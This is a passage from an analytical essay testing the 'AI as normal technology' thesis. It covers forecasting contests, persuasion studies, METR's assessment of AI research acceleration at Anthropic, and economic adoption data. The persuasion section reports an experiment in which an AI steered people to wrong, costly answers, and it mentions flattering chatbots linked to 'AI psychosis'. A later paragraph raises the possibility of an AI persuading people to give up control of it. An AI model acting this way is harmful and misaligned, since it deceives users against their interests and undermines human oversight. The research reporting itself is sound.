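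The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute compares them with AI forecasts on later questions by using a statistical adjustment that it acknowledges gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises more objections. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are good. The superforecasters seldom updated their forecasts and worked mostly alone, although a large randomised trial had found that teams do better than individuals. Some of the supposed real-world questions were about sports scores and temperature records. And an AI that sees a market's price can repeat it. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

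That last problem matters most for the idea that people are already near the limit of possible accuracy. An AI that reaches human accuracy by copying people's combined opinion will stop improving at about the human level, which would look just like evidence for that limit.

### What would settle the forecasting prediction?

So far AI has drawn level with people. An improving AI should catch up whether or not people are near the limit of what is possible, and should then stop only if they are. A tie is therefore about equally likely on either view, and the next year or two of results should be much more informative than the last two. In July, Alexander called this prediction a "great test case" on Astral Codex Ten and expected a decisive answer within two years. He admitted that he had thought about it longer than any other prediction of Narayanan and Kapoor's without finding a decisive refutation.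 By November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) described AI as equalling or beating the best people on traditional questions, though "equalling" fits the evidence from teams better.

A fair test needs a minimum lead, and five points a question on Metaculus's scale would be reasonable. It would mean that when a human team gave 70 per cent to something that happened, the AI typically gave about 74 per cent. The professionals' lead in 2024 was roughly twice that. In spring 2026 the margin of error over 99 questions was about 3.6 points either way, so a five-point lead would be detectable in a single season. A one-point lead would be much harder to establish, because getting the margin of error down to one point would take about 1,300 questions with the same variation between them.

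The questions should also be geopolitical, because the prediction is about geopolitics, and some should run for longer than a few months. No participant should be able to see market prices. There should be two human teams that each discuss and update their forecasts, one with search engines and spreadsheets and the other with the same AI it is competing against. Top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis, so contests that don't control for this may be comparing AI with people partly relying on AI.

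If the AI beat the team with ordinary tools by five points for several seasons, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, as worded, would have failed. The AI-assisted team's result would matter more to their wider view that people equipped with AI will stay ahead of AI working alone. If that team did no better than its AI, the people on it would be adding nothing to accuracy.

### Persuading people to act against their own interest

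The evidence on persuasion is thinner, because most experiments measure opinions. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age and political leaning. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with those details was more persuasive than the human opponents 64 per cent of the time. However, those opponents were ordinary participants, and people gave up nothing by agreeing a little more with a debating proposition.

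In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, which suggests that developers could make models considerably more persuasive if they tried, but again the researchers measured attitudes. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

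*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the prediction. Participants took a quiz that paid more for correct answers, while a persuader chatted with them and tried to steer them towards a particular answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. Participants went along with the AI about 68 per cent of the time and with the human persuaders about 60 per cent. The AI was also better at steering people to wrong answers, and those people earned less as a result.

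So people did act against their own financial interest, and an AI was better than people at getting them to do it. Whether this counts against Narayanan and Kapoor depends partly on whether to include people who act against their interest because they were misled. The participants wanted to answer correctly and believed they were doing so, just as a fraud victim believes the investment is real. Excluding such cases would be odd, since fraud is among the main reasons to worry about persuasive AI. It also depends on which people the AI has to beat. The human persuaders had a bonus as a reason to try hard, but not necessarily any training, and a practised salesman or con artist might have done better than Claude. The stakes were also small, and people may be much more careful with their savings than with a quiz bonus.

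A better test would compare a current model with experienced fundraisers or sales staff, measuring how much of their own money participants gave up knowing the cost. Ethics committees would rightly keep the sums low. For larger stakes, the best evidence would probably come from comparing how often real frauds succeed when run by AI and when run by people.

Comparing how persuasive AI and people are in single conversations would miss some of the danger. An AI no more persuasive than a competent swindler could talk to a million people at once, and to each of them every day for months. AI can also cause harm when nobody intends to persuade anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised when they wrote in 2025, but that the harmful effects of chatbots that flatter their users, including what people call "AI psychosis", surprised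 most observers.

### How much would a failed prediction matter?

If AI became a much better forecaster than any human team, Narayanan and Kapoor would lose one of their two examples of tasks in which people are near the limit. Their doubts about superintelligence would look weaker, because forecasting draws on many abilities and they chose the example themselves. Their argument about slow diffusion would be weakened much less, because a forecast is useful only if somebody acts on it, and people might not. For example, Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, which his own movement is working towards, and they gave it chances of 1 and 2.2 per cent. He decided that the question was probably outside what they were good at. He may have been right, but a government minister or chief executive could say the same about any unwelcome forecast.

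Being wrong about persuasion would damage the normal-technology thesis more, because many of the limits on AI outside the laboratory are people who have to be convinced, such as regulators, managers and voters. AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to get past some of these obstacles by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. If AI were far more persuasive than any person, institutions might no longer reliably slow it down. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety would also be weaker, since it depends on people controlling AI systems, and a sufficiently persuasive system could talk them out of doing so.

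If both predictions hold, that won't weaken the rapid-transformation thesis nearly as much. Alexander suggests that if AI levels off at the standard of the best human forecasters, the human level may be special in some way, and AI may level off in research too. That seems too generous to his opponents. Chance limits how well anyone can predict an election, but not how well they can prove a theorem or make a program run faster, and AI research is mostly closer to those tasks than to forecasting.

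## Is AI already accelerating AI research?

Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research would support the rapid-transformation thesis much more strongly than forecasting contest results do. In November 2026, after eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main cause. In July, Kapoor and colleagues had reported that AI agents working alone on open-ended research questions wrote papers that experts on those questions rejected.

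### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and Anthropic's own use of AI. They also saw scores for unreleased models. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

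METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a clear test of success, such as fixing a bug so that a program runs correctly. METR describes the estimate as highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

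METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that part midway.

### Where the factor of two comes from

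The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

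The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. When METR's staff varied their method of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When they included models from all developers, it fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first explanation is right, some of the apparent acceleration comes from underrating those earlier models.

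The graph also depends on which models it includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump when the company introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its Opus models, and no other change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, redrew the graph several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. That would still be an acceleration, but part of the year's gain would come from a step that Anthropic may not be able to repeat every year.

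"Twice as fast" also assumes that a point at the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. Nobody can check this directly, because a point has no natural size. Models are approaching the maximum scores on the benchmarks behind Anthropic's index, which leaves fewer hard questions to separate the newest ones.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR's staff guess that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. On a simple reading, this means progress at Anthropic would be about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, and is twice the old rate with it. The staff are confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the change. They think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

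Those other factors could include better training methods. Epoch AI had earlier found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures of AI progress, and attributed it to reasoning models, which people had developed. So an acceleration by itself is weak evidence that AI caused it, and METR's judgement about the cause is at least as important as its estimate of the speed.

Readers can check much less of that judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to say how far its conclusions depended on the missing material, and it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.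 It also noted that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised the redactions.

Another gap between Anthropic's public and private statements makes the redactions more troubling. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company's estimate was to two.

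A factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The test is whether overall progress is at least twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and whether the automation of research could plausibly explain the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

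OpenAI has published figures for how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed set of unseen data from its own codebase, measured before the training that turns a model into an assistant. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

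The sevenfold and twofold changes measure different things. The Epoch index and a similar METR index show no matching break in the trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use extra output, the text they write while working on a problem. If so, a model could get much better at predicting text without improving as much at finishing tasks. The data also can't show whether AI caused the improvement, since larger training runs or better training data can reduce the error too.

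### How long a task can AI finish?

The time horizon is METR's best-known measure of AI progress. To calculate it, METR records or estimates how long skilled people take over a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR fits a curve in which the agent's chance of success depends on the time *t* that a person needs:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

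Here *h* is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon for 80 per cent success is always shorter. If β is 1, it is a quarter of *h*.

An agent with a horizon of a week still fails half of the tasks that take a person a week, and it may finish the others in an hour. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent works unsupervised for a week, or that it can do whatever a person does in a week.

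For years the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. In November 2026 METR published a new estimate for the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new estimate was about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. The leading models' horizon therefore doubled three times within a year, from about five hours to about forty.

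A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold rise each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already put the pace at tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argued that AI companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and could not keep doing so once it took up a large part of their computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

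The exact values are less reliable than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The test had few very long tasks, METR had often guessed how long those would take a person, and the model could already do most of the tasks in the test. Understanding AI reasonably concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been a statistical artefact. METR has since added much longer tasks.

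The same multiple of human time doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the older part of the trend more than the recent part, because the leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago, and above that length the relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time is close to a straight line.

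*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, includes longer tasks and some that can't be scored automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at designing tests, though. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

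### Two open-ended questions

Designing a good test is only a small part of research. Kapoor's group wanted to know whether an agent could carry out a whole project, and thought they couldn't tell from existing evidence. Most tests of AI's research ability use narrow tasks with checkable answers. Some researchers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind peer review, but reviewers have too much to read, and their decisions depend partly on luck.

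Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) devised *shadow evaluations* in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took two papers that researchers had written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published, so agents couldn't find the answers online. They gave agents the central question of each paper, six days and $3,000 of model credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

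Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures. The most surprising is probably that the agents didn't follow concrete instructions. According to the accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they ignored explicit rules on how much time to spend exploring, how often to use AI tools to review their own work, and how long the paper could be. Following such rules should be easier than choosing a promising idea, which takes taste that even experts struggle to describe.

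Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that succeeded at half of such projects would fail two out of two a quarter of the time, and one that succeeded at three quarters would do so about 6 per cent of the time. NeurIPS also rejects most submissions, so a rejection doesn't show that an agent is worse than an ordinary researcher.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have judged a different approach harshly. But their experience also made them unusually well placed to spot a shallow analysis or an experiment that didn't address the question. A larger study could give the same graders a mix of papers by agents and by other people, without telling them which were which.

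The agents also used models available by July, and Anthropic, OpenAI and others have since released stronger ones, including Opus 5.5. Horizons on well-specified tasks are doubling every 3.6 months, so a result from July could already be out of date, although nobody knows whether performance on open-ended research has improved nearly as fast.

### Why both findings can be true

METR measured how fast a company's models improve when people and AI work together, while Kirgis and colleagues measured what AI could do without people. An agent that would produce a poor paper alone can still do a lot of useful work for a researcher who chooses the question, notices when an experiment has gone wrong and throws away bad ideas. METR itself reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training with full autonomy, though Anthropic's researchers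 saw "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

Anthropic's researchers can also spend more on AI than an academic team. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day, many times what the shadow evaluations cost over six days. More money might not make an agent follow instructions, but it would allow more attempts, and a person could keep the best one.

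OpenAI's data show this division of labour most clearly. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judged results and decided which ideas to pursue. OpenAI expected overall progress to increase less than the amount of code its staff wrote or the number of experiments they ran, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

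OpenAI published more detailed figures in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents finished 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Their weak spots therefore include some kinds of programming, where AI is supposed to be strongest, as well as taste and judgement.

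A 50 per cent horizon of a working week on METR's tasks corresponds to a few hours, at best, on tasks that OpenAI's employees wanted done. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the two at 80 per cent success, where the gap is larger. For the same models, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents could reach 80 per cent success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes.

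Critics of Naam's comparison have pointed out that some of the real tasks may be impossible. If 15 per cent of the tasks that staff give to agents were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94 per cent of the rest to reach the 80 per cent target. Staff may also give agents only the tasks that look suitable, which would instead raise the agents' success rate.

A constant 33-fold gap need not undermine the rapid-transformation thesis, since it amounts to about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon on real tasks rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks predicted. Four months is short, but if the difference in growth rates persisted for another year, extrapolating from METR's chart would be a poor way to predict when AI could take over research.

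### Programmers, code and discoveries

Researchers have tried to measure AI's help more directly by observing what people get done with it. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The tools have since changed so much that this result is mainly of historical interest, and newer data discussed in METR's February 2026 progress report suggested a speed-up.

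One finding from that work has held up better. When METR gave an agent some of the trial's real tasks, its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review (METR, 2025). In March 2026, METR researchers reported that maintainers of real projects would have rejected about half of the agents' test-passing solutions on a popular coding benchmark. A programmer still has to bring such code up to standard, and benchmark scores don't measure that work.

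Counting code, by contrast, overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic said that its staff merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a METR note of July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued that, on standard economic assumptions, this implied that coding agents had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Productivity rises much less than the amount of code because people do more of whatever becomes easier, including tasks that weren't worth doing before.

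Staff surveys can also mislead. In May, METR reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR concluded that the results showed very little, because the sample was small, the questions were crude and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

Another approach is to count results that are useful whoever produced them. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026) uses public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for changes in the rate of discovery that language models might explain. This avoids the artificiality of benchmarks and the optimism of surveys. However, a rising count can also mean that more people are looking, or that AI has made it easier to report minor security flaws. The study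 appeared in August, before AI proved the local smoothing conjecture in October. It also covers fields in which people can usually check a discovery quickly, so it is a better guide to well-specified research than to open-ended research.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra thinks METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most important news about AI risk in the past couple of years. She did not work on it or see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two.

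Cotra argues that AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because she is unsure how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

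Second, finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important, so that progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold speed-up then requires four to nine times as much labour.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Researchers then need increasing help to maintain the new pace, so Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models, which fits her estimate, although METR had found good reasons to distrust such reports.

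The second step is very sensitive to the assumption about labour. If progress in algorithms is proportional to labour raised to the power α, speeding up that progress by a factor of s requires s^(1/α) times as much labour.

| Importance of labour (α) | Extra labour needed for algorithms to improve twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
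| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |

A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with what agents can do. By Amdahl's law, it requires AI to do at least 90 per cent of researchers' work. Agents at OpenAI failed more than half of tasks that take a few hours, and METR found no major part of model training at Anthropic that AI could handle alone. Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI, or its staff may have moved to the kinds of work that AI speeds up most. But labour may also matter more than Cotra assumes, or the true acceleration may be closer to 1.4 than 2.

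The extrapolation to superintelligence assumes that this speed-up compounds. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, earlier than the *AI 2027* team had projected, but she doesn't present this as her own forecast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

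On her assumptions, algorithms and training computing power used to contribute equally to progress, and AI now gives researchers a ninefold gain. If that gain doubled to eighteenfold, algorithms would improve about 4.2 times as fast as they used to, compared with 3 times now. Overall progress would go from 2 to 2.6 times its old rate, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. To reach superintelligence within a year this way, AI's contribution would have to double many times over, unless superintelligence is already fairly close.

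Tom Davidson, who has written on intelligence explosions for Forethought, takes METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He considers it only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence, because that depends on whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI research is strong enough even with a fixed amount of computing power. METR's results can't test this directly, since Anthropic's supply of chips was growing throughout the period studied.

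The size of the effect surprised even some people who expect AI to advance quickly. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly, because he already expected something similar.

Kapoor commented in November on METR's newer tests rather than on its assessment of Anthropic. He welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations, said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and called for much more work. This fits what he and Narayanan have argued about benchmarks, but it leaves open how they would explain a company whose models improve twice as fast. Their thesis is compatible with a faster laboratory, as Narayanan acknowledged in July. Agents that chose good research questions and answered them on their own would be harder to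 reconcile with it, because the external-limits argument gives little reason for that ability to stop at AI research.

The next year of data from Anthropic should help distinguish Cotra's extrapolation from the more cautious readings. If AI's contribution is compounding, the company's index should soon rise by clearly more than 29 points a year. If much of the gain came from a larger family of models or a new training method, the rate should stay about the same or fall back towards 15. Anthropic will need harder benchmarks to tell the difference, because a model that already answers nearly every question correctly can't score much higher.

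## Is AI spreading through the economy at the pace of earlier technologies?

Better models change the economy only when people outside the laboratory use them. By August 2026, about half of American employees were using AI at work at least occasionally. Whether that is fast depends on the measure, and people who argue about speed mix up four of them: how many people have tried AI, how much they use it, how many firms have reorganised around it, and how much it has raised economic output. The number of people who have tried AI is already large, but the gain in output is still small.

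### Four measures, four answers

The polling company Gallup surveys a random sample of American employees and publishes the results in *Artificial Intelligence*. The data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* draws on Bick, Blandin and Deming's own survey of working-age Americans, which also asks about hours. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses, and Lichtenberg (2026) reports its latest figure in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The consultancy McKinsey asks companies about profits, most recently in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026).

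| Measure | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI at work at least a few times a year | US employees, August 2026 (Gallup) | 53% |
| Uses AI at work daily | US employees, August 2026 (Gallup) | 16% |
| Used generative AI for work last week | Employed adults aged 18–64, second quarter of 2026 (Bick and colleagues) | 39.2% |
| Share of work hours in which AI helps | The same group | 6.3% |
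| Business used AI in any function in the past two weeks | US businesses, latest figure in December 2026 (Census Bureau) | 25.0% |
| Strongly agrees that AI has transformed how work gets done | Employees of organisations that have adopted AI, May 2026 (Gallup) | 14% |
| Share of work hours that AI saves | Employed adults aged 18–64, second quarter of 2026 (Bick and colleagues) | 2.2% |
| AI has had any effect on operating profit | Companies, August 2026 (McKinsey) | 37%, unchanged |

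People can cite figures on American workers for mid-2026 to argue either that AI is everywhere (53 per cent) or that it has hardly arrived (6.3 per cent).

AI use is also limited within jobs. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But among particular tasks, such as preparing a report, fewer than 3 per cent are ones where most of the people doing the task use AI for it. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

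A few workers get most of the time savings from AI. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer for *AI and Time at Work*. Of those with jobs, 9 per cent estimated that AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. The average across all workers is therefore a poor guide to how much time a typical worker saves.

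### What counts as a firm that uses AI?

The Census Bureau's figure depends heavily on wording and weighting. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bookkeeper's chatbot counts under the new question but might not have counted under the old one, so part of the jump in a chart that joins the two series comes from the change in wording.

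Under the new wording, adoption has risen steadily. It was between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and has since reached 25 per cent. The latest figure is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

Most businesses are tiny, so a count of businesses is a poor measure of where people work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that, at about the same time, 41 per cent of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from employees who use AI without the knowledge of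 whoever fills in their employer's Census form.

None of these figures shows whether a firm has changed how it works, though Gallup's question about transformation comes closest. In August, 49 per cent of employees said their organisation had integrated AI. If 14 per cent of that group strongly agree that it has transformed the work, as in May, they make up about 7 per cent of all employees. "Strongly agree" is a strict standard, and an employee may not notice changes elsewhere in the company. Even so, 7 per cent is not much after nearly four years of ChatGPT, and this is the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take longest.

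### From saved hours to higher output

Suppose AI makes a set of tasks 30 per cent cheaper, and those tasks make up 5 per cent of a company's costs. Total costs then fall by

0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5%.

If a set of tasks makes up 5 per cent of a company's costs, AI that did them for free would cut total costs by only 5 per cent. A large saving on one task can therefore be hard to find in the company's accounts. The saving becomes important when AI can do more of the company's tasks, or when the cheaper tasks let the company do something new.

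The survey data resemble this example. AI assists with 6.3 of every 100 working hours and saves about 2.2 hours, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Without AI, the same work would presumably have taken 8.5 hours, so AI cuts the time needed for about a twelfth of all work by about a quarter. In 2024, the saving was 1.6 per cent of hours. If workers turned all the extra time into output, the increase since then would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to growth.

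That would matter to an economist, since rich economies often grow at only about 2 per cent a year. But the estimate is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them and may not spend the saved time on more work. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out anything people do with AI that they wouldn't have attempted without it.

McKinsey's unchanged 37 per cent is the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit, so the effect could grow at every one of those companies without changing the figure. Competition can also pass the gains to customers. If every law firm drafts contracts in half the time and cuts its prices to match, clients benefit but the firms' profits stay the same.

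AI revenue, by contrast, has been growing at an increasing rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, prefers revenue to benchmarks because it is hard to game. Companies are unlikely to keep paying for something useless, especially when free models are available. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July.

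That revenue is still less than a thousandth of world output. If it keeps tripling each year, it will pass 1 per cent of today's output in about two years and 10 per cent in about four. Very few products have grown this fast at such a size, which is why revenue impresses people who expect rapid change. The growth may not continue, because the companies would have to sell to customers who have so far had little use for AI, and Todd thought a shortage of computing power would slow Anthropic's growth. Revenue also does not directly measure gains in output. Customers may be getting much more than they pay for, or they may be experimenting with a budget they will later cut.

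### Faster than the personal computer?

Narayanan and Kapoor call the debate about the speed of diffusion "surreal" because the two sides disagree about the present, for which data exist. They argue that many claims of record-breaking adoption confuse diffusion with deployment. A company deploys a new model by making it available to users. Diffusion depends on how many of them use it, how long they use it and what they use it for.

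Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Instagram is of little use until a person's friends have joined, Spotify was at first invitation-only, and Netflix required a subscription. The chart also stops after two months, when most users were still curious early adopters. Over the following year, Narayanan and Kapoor say, ChatGPT grew only from about 100 million users to 200 million. But in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The chart was poor evidence, but the people who circulated it were right that an enormous number of people would use ChatGPT.

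*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores cost and how much people use the technology. A family in the early 1980s had to spend a large sum on a computer and would then probably use it a good deal, whereas anyone with a phone can try ChatGPT for free and forget about it. Bick, Blandin and Deming also looked at use at work alone, and found that AI had spread about as fast as the personal computer. That seems the fairest short answer, at least for the first two years.

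In AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander doubts that hours of use are the right measure of a technology's importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. If a White House staffer used a chatbot to work out tariff rates, as several news outlets suspected in April 2025 and the government denied, a single session would have affected world trade.

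Alexander's main objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Alexander considers those systems outdated products of the 2010s. A hospital had to buy a sepsis predictor, install it and train its doctors to use it, whereas doctors can open ChatGPT on their own. He cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, a figure he finds believable as a doctor.

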